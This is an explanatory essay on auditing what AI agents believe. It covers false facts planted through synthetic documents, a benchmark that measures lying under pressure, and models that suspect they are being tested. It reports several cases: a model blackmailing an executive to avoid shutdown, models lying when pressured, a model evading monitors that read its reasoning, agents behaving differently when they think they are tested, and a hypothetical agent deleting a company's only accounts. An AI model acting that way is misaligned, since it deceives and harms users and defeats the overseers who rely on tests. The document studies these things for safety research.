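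Delete at once: p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

Compare, then delete only a duplicate: p − 0.2

Leave the file alone: 0

Deleting at once is the best option only if p, the agent's probability that the file is a duplicate, is above about 0.98. An agent that was 95% sure would expect 0.5 points from deleting at once and 0.75 from comparing first, so it would compare. If an agent that plans well and wants the points deletes the file without comparing, it must be almost certain that the file is a duplicate.

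Say the agent deletes the file at once in 18 of 20 runs. The auditor then adds a line to the server's file listing, stating that the backup failed and no other copy exists, and the agent deletes the file in only 2 of 20 runs. We would expect this change if the agent had falsely believed that a backup existed. But the agent may instead have read the line as a sign that someone was watching, or planned more carefully because the line drew its attention to the file. The auditor should also try a line that draws attention to the file without mentioning the backup, such as a reminder that the finance team owns it. If the agent still deletes the file in 17 of 20 runs, the information about the backup probably made the difference. If the reminder reduces deletions just as much, the auditor has learned little about what the agent believed.

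The agent may keep deleting the file even after the correction. It may distrust the new line because it could be out of date or written by an attacker. It may plan badly, for example by running a script that removes everything older than a year without realising that this includes the accounts. Or it may care only about freeing space, whatever points the auditor offers. To separate these explanations, the auditor can first have the agent open the backup folder and see that it is empty. If the deletions continue, the auditor can offer the agent a direct choice between keeping this one file and destroying the company's only accounts.

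| Explanation | Original task | Line about the failed backup | Agent sees the empty folder | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, trusts the correction | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| False belief, distrusts the correction | Deletes | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Knows the facts but plans badly | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Keeps |
| Doesn't care about the accounts | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

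Real results will be less tidy, because an agent can have more than one of these problems. It may also have a different false belief from the one the auditor had in mind. An agent that knows there is no other copy, but thinks it can restore deleted files, would look like a bad planner in this table. Showing it a deleted file that it can't restore would correct that mistake, and wouldn't help an agent that planned badly. (The methods for fitting an agent's mistaken model of the world, or for extracting the model by which it judges its own success, search for such errors more systematically.)

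Steps four and five of the test closely match a behavioural definition of belief by Ward and colleagues, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it observed the statement to be false. The second condition excludes the agent that doesn't care about the accounts. That agent deletes the file whatever it sees, so we can't infer any belief about the backup from its behaviour.

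The definition treats belief as all or nothing, so the verdict depends on the choices the auditor offers. An agent that is 95% sure the file is a duplicate would delete it at once if it had no way to compare the files, as a certain agent would. If it can compare them for a 0.2-point deduction, it no longer acts as if it were certain. An auditor should therefore report the payoffs along with the verdict.

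### False facts planted by researchers

Researchers can train a model to believe something false and see which tests reveal the belief, just as they have tested audits on models trained to keep secrets. The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, described by Rowan Wang and colleagues in 2025. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false claim for granted, and the researchers train a second model on them.

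Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some facts were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible technical falsehoods, or invented versions of events from before or after the model's training data ended. For comparison, they also simply told the model each false fact, using the most convincing of 20 prompts.

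One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model about each fact directly, and also tested whether it used the fact in other work and stuck to it when challenged.

| Test | Example or method | Model told the fact in its prompt | Model trained on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Usually uses the false fact | Usually uses the false fact |
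| Indirect consequence | Describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen | Often reasons from it | Often reasons from it |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget | Often reasons from it | Often reasons from it |
| Warning | Tell the model that its training included something false | Belief falls substantially | Belief falls slightly |
| Debate | Have another model argue against the fact for four turns | Often gives it up | Usually keeps it |

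The main exception was the absurd facts, which the trained models abandoned much more readily when challenged. A third method, which edits the model's weights directly, did poorly throughout. Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and it rarely rejected them even when allowed to reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments).

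As the first three rows show, an auditor can't rely on a practical task alone, because a model that merely goes along with its prompt can write the same oven code as one that has absorbed the false fact. The challenges do separate the two, but they conflict with step five of the file test, in which a false belief should give way to the correct information. In that test, a model that keeps a false belief through four turns of debate would look like an agent that distrusts the correction. Whether a believer should give way depends on the quality of the evidence. Someone who really believes that the backup exists should hold firm when a stranger says "are you sure?" and change their mind when they see the empty folder. An auditor can calibrate the challenges by using them on some of the model's true beliefs and comparing how readily it gives those up.

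The tests don't always agree on whether a model has a belief. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, an Alignment Forum post that replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, and that measuring them is the main problem. On that view, an auditor should report which tasks a false belief affects, because a model that recognises the error when it reviews a text can still use it in an engineering calculation.

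The experiment's tests were easier than an audit in two ways. The judge, another language model, had descriptions of both the true fact and the false one, and only had to decide which of them an answer fitted. The results therefore show that such tests can confirm a suspected false belief, but not that they would find an unsuspected one. The judge also skipped ambiguous answers, so the reported rates exclude them. An auditor needs the original model as a baseline, because agreement with a false fact doesn't prove that training caused it. For events after its training data ended, the original model often favoured the false version too, because the real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising.

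Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activations, using ordinary true and false statements. These probes mostly classified the false facts as true, whether the researchers had planted them by training or only stated them in a prompt. Yet the prompted models abandoned the facts under pressure. A stricter probe, designed to separate the planted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of them but missed all the invented events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise.

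A planted belief may also fail to have its intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to cheat in later training from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they didn't. Planting one belief can also change others. In experiments described in the LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always apply the false fact to related ones. Researchers who use such models to test an audit therefore know which belief they tried to plant,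 but still have to check what else they changed.

### One model for any false fact

Training a new model for every false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to build a single model that believes any false statement placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the tag before it, then tested the model on false facts that were not in the training data. One of their examples is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and they might then ask the model roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is.

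The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that follow the false fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. In one comparison on 80 unseen facts, the original model followed the false fact in 30% of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. In most of the answers that seemed to show belief, the model was openly following instructions.

On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about indirect consequences and rough estimates, the new model came close to models trained on one fact each, except for events dated after its training data ended. It abandoned the false fact more often than those models in one test where the user asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative sources state the opposite.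 An answer counts in this test only if the model still asserts the false fact at the end.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate further in several tests, but it also made the rate harder to interpret, because a model can learn to stop citing the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. So they used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model answered. These words were common when the original model processed a false fact and rare in both trained models. This suggests that the trained models weren't internally rejecting the fact, although they might still disbelieve it in a way that the chosen words don't capture.

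### Why a lie needs a belief

Suppose the agent that deleted the accounts file tells its user that it removed a duplicate. This is an honest mistake if the agent believed it, and a lie if the agent knew the file was the only copy. The statement is false either way, so an auditor who only checks statements against the facts can't tell which it was. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes the general point that we must say what an AI system's beliefs are before we can say what honesty means for it.

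On the traditional definition, lying means saying something you believe is false in order to make the listener believe it. Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural notion of belief to both sides of a deception. The target must come to believe something false, and the deceiver must not act as though it were true. In the deletion case, the auditor could later ask the agent for a figure from the accounts. An agent that thought it had removed a duplicate would look for the other copy. An agent that rebuilds the figure from old invoices without looking probably already knew at the time of the deletion that there was no other copy, unless it found out afterwards.

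*AI Deception* (2023) uses a looser definition: a system behaves deceptively if it systematically causes others to form false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The system doesn't need to have a goal of producing false beliefs, so an auditor can avoid the hardest question about its mind. The auditor still has to establish what the listeners believe, but people are easier to question than the system. Meeting this definition doesn't by itself show whether the system held the false beliefs too, which affects what a developer should fix.

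Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure lying by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model an incentive to answer falsely, such as by casting it as someone who must defend a claim in public. In separate conversations, neutral prompts ask the same question three times, and for yes-or-no statements two further questions check related details. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contradictory answer under pressure counts as a lie. If they disagree, the model counts as having no belief about the statement, so its answer under pressure can't count as a lie.

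The 2025 paper lists results for ten models, which lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty). As a check, the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

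Scores have since improved a great deal, and the best model on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard avoids lying in 96.3% of examples. But that figure includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no consistent belief, which together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. Such a model may therefore be openly honest only 61% to 71% of the time. A model could also raise its score by becoming less consistent in its beliefs. In 27% of the examples, the relevant facts are in the prompt, and the benchmark assumes, without testing, that the model believes them.

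Models haven't become steadily more honest. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often asserts claims it knows to be false when a system prompt tells it to. Role-play complicates such findings, because saying something false in character isn't lying. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a version of the benchmark that doesn't count answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, and reports dishonesty rates of 1.9% for Grok 4.6 and 0.7% for Grok 4.5. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company had earlier released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the 50% limit in its own framework. The models and the grading both differ, so the fall from 71.9% to 1.9% can't all be credited to greater honesty.

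MASK's most basic limitation is that it measures a model's belief using another of the model's statements. A model that gave the same false answer in the neutral conversations as under pressure would count as honest but mistaken. MASK therefore detects only lies that depend on the pressure. To catch a lie that the model tells everyone, an auditor would need evidence from the model's choices, such as where it looks for the missing accounts.

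### The belief that it is all a test

*Smarter models lie less*, a forum post about these results, points out that a sufficiently capable model could tell staged scenarios from real conversations and behave honestly only in the staged ones. Unlike a belief about a backup, the belief "this is a test" can change all the other behaviour an auditor is trying to measure.

The belief that the situation is a test could also have produced the last row of the deletion table. An agent that keeps deleting the accounts after every correction may care about real accounts but think that everything on the server is fake. The usual remedy of supplying the correct information is of little use here. Telling the agent "this is real" would be false in a test, and in a real situation the agent would have no reason to believe it, since a test designer might write the same thing.

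Models now often raise the possibility that they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts. The news site Forkast gives a figure of 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, from tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research. The newsletter Transformer notes that the true rate may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*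 (2026) likewise acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), found more signs that this later model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The best-known comparison of behaviour under the two beliefs comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, they told the model to first consider whether the situation was real or an evaluation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it said it was being evaluated.

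The gap is large, but the belief may not have caused all of it. The model reached its own conclusion in each run, and taking the threat of shutdown seriously may have led it both to call the situation real and to resort to blackmail. It may also have said "real" or "evaluation" without believing it. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign clues about whether the situation is real, while keeping the threat and the opportunity for blackmail the same.

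If the belief did cause the difference, the consequences for an audit would be serious. Suppose a model with these two rates thinks it is being tested in 80% of test runs and in 5% of real ones. Its rate of blackmail would be

In tests: 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1% = 16%

In real use: 0.05 × 6.5% + 0.95 × 55.1% = 53%

An auditor who took the test result at face value would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than three.

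A clean record has the same problem. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 test runs, its rate of misbehaviour in runs like those is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Suppose it mentions being tested in 411 of them. Leaving those out raises the limit only to about 0.5%, but the model may have suspected a test in some of the other 589 runs without mentioning it. If it believed only 50 runs were real, the record is compatible with misbehaviour in up to about 6% of the situations it believes are real. If it believed none were real, the record provides no evidence about those situations. The limit therefore depends on how often the model suspected a test without mentioning it, which can't be determined by reading its answers.

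If a model suspects that it is being tested, one proposed solution is to make it falsely believe that it isn't. Sutradhar and Roger tried this by putting statements about the situation in their special tag, in scenarios taken from Lynch and colleagues. The tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt or editing the scenario, partly because the small models they studied often acted as if they believed the ordinary prompt. They do not claim that the models believed the statements, because behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a statement or is only going along with it.

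An auditor can partly avoid the question of whether the agent suspects a test by building tests from real work. The auditor takes records of tasks the agent has already done for customers, adds a temptation to some of them, such as an unprotected password, and mixes these with unaltered records. If neither the agent nor another capable model can pick out the altered tasks better than chance, the agent should be about equally suspicious of both kinds. It might think that everything is a test, or that nothing is, but its behaviour in the altered tasks would still be a fair guide to how it would respond to the same temptation at work. However, the agent would have to try its best to tell the tasks apart, and it could pretend not to see the difference.

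An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if the agent acts on it. If the agent treats a staged server exactly as it would a real one, an auditor can't tell which it thinks it is on, but its test results still apply to real servers. An agent that behaves worse when it suspects a test is dangerous because it will sometimes mistake a real system for a test. For example, it may take a customer's live database for a practice copy and delete the data without checking.
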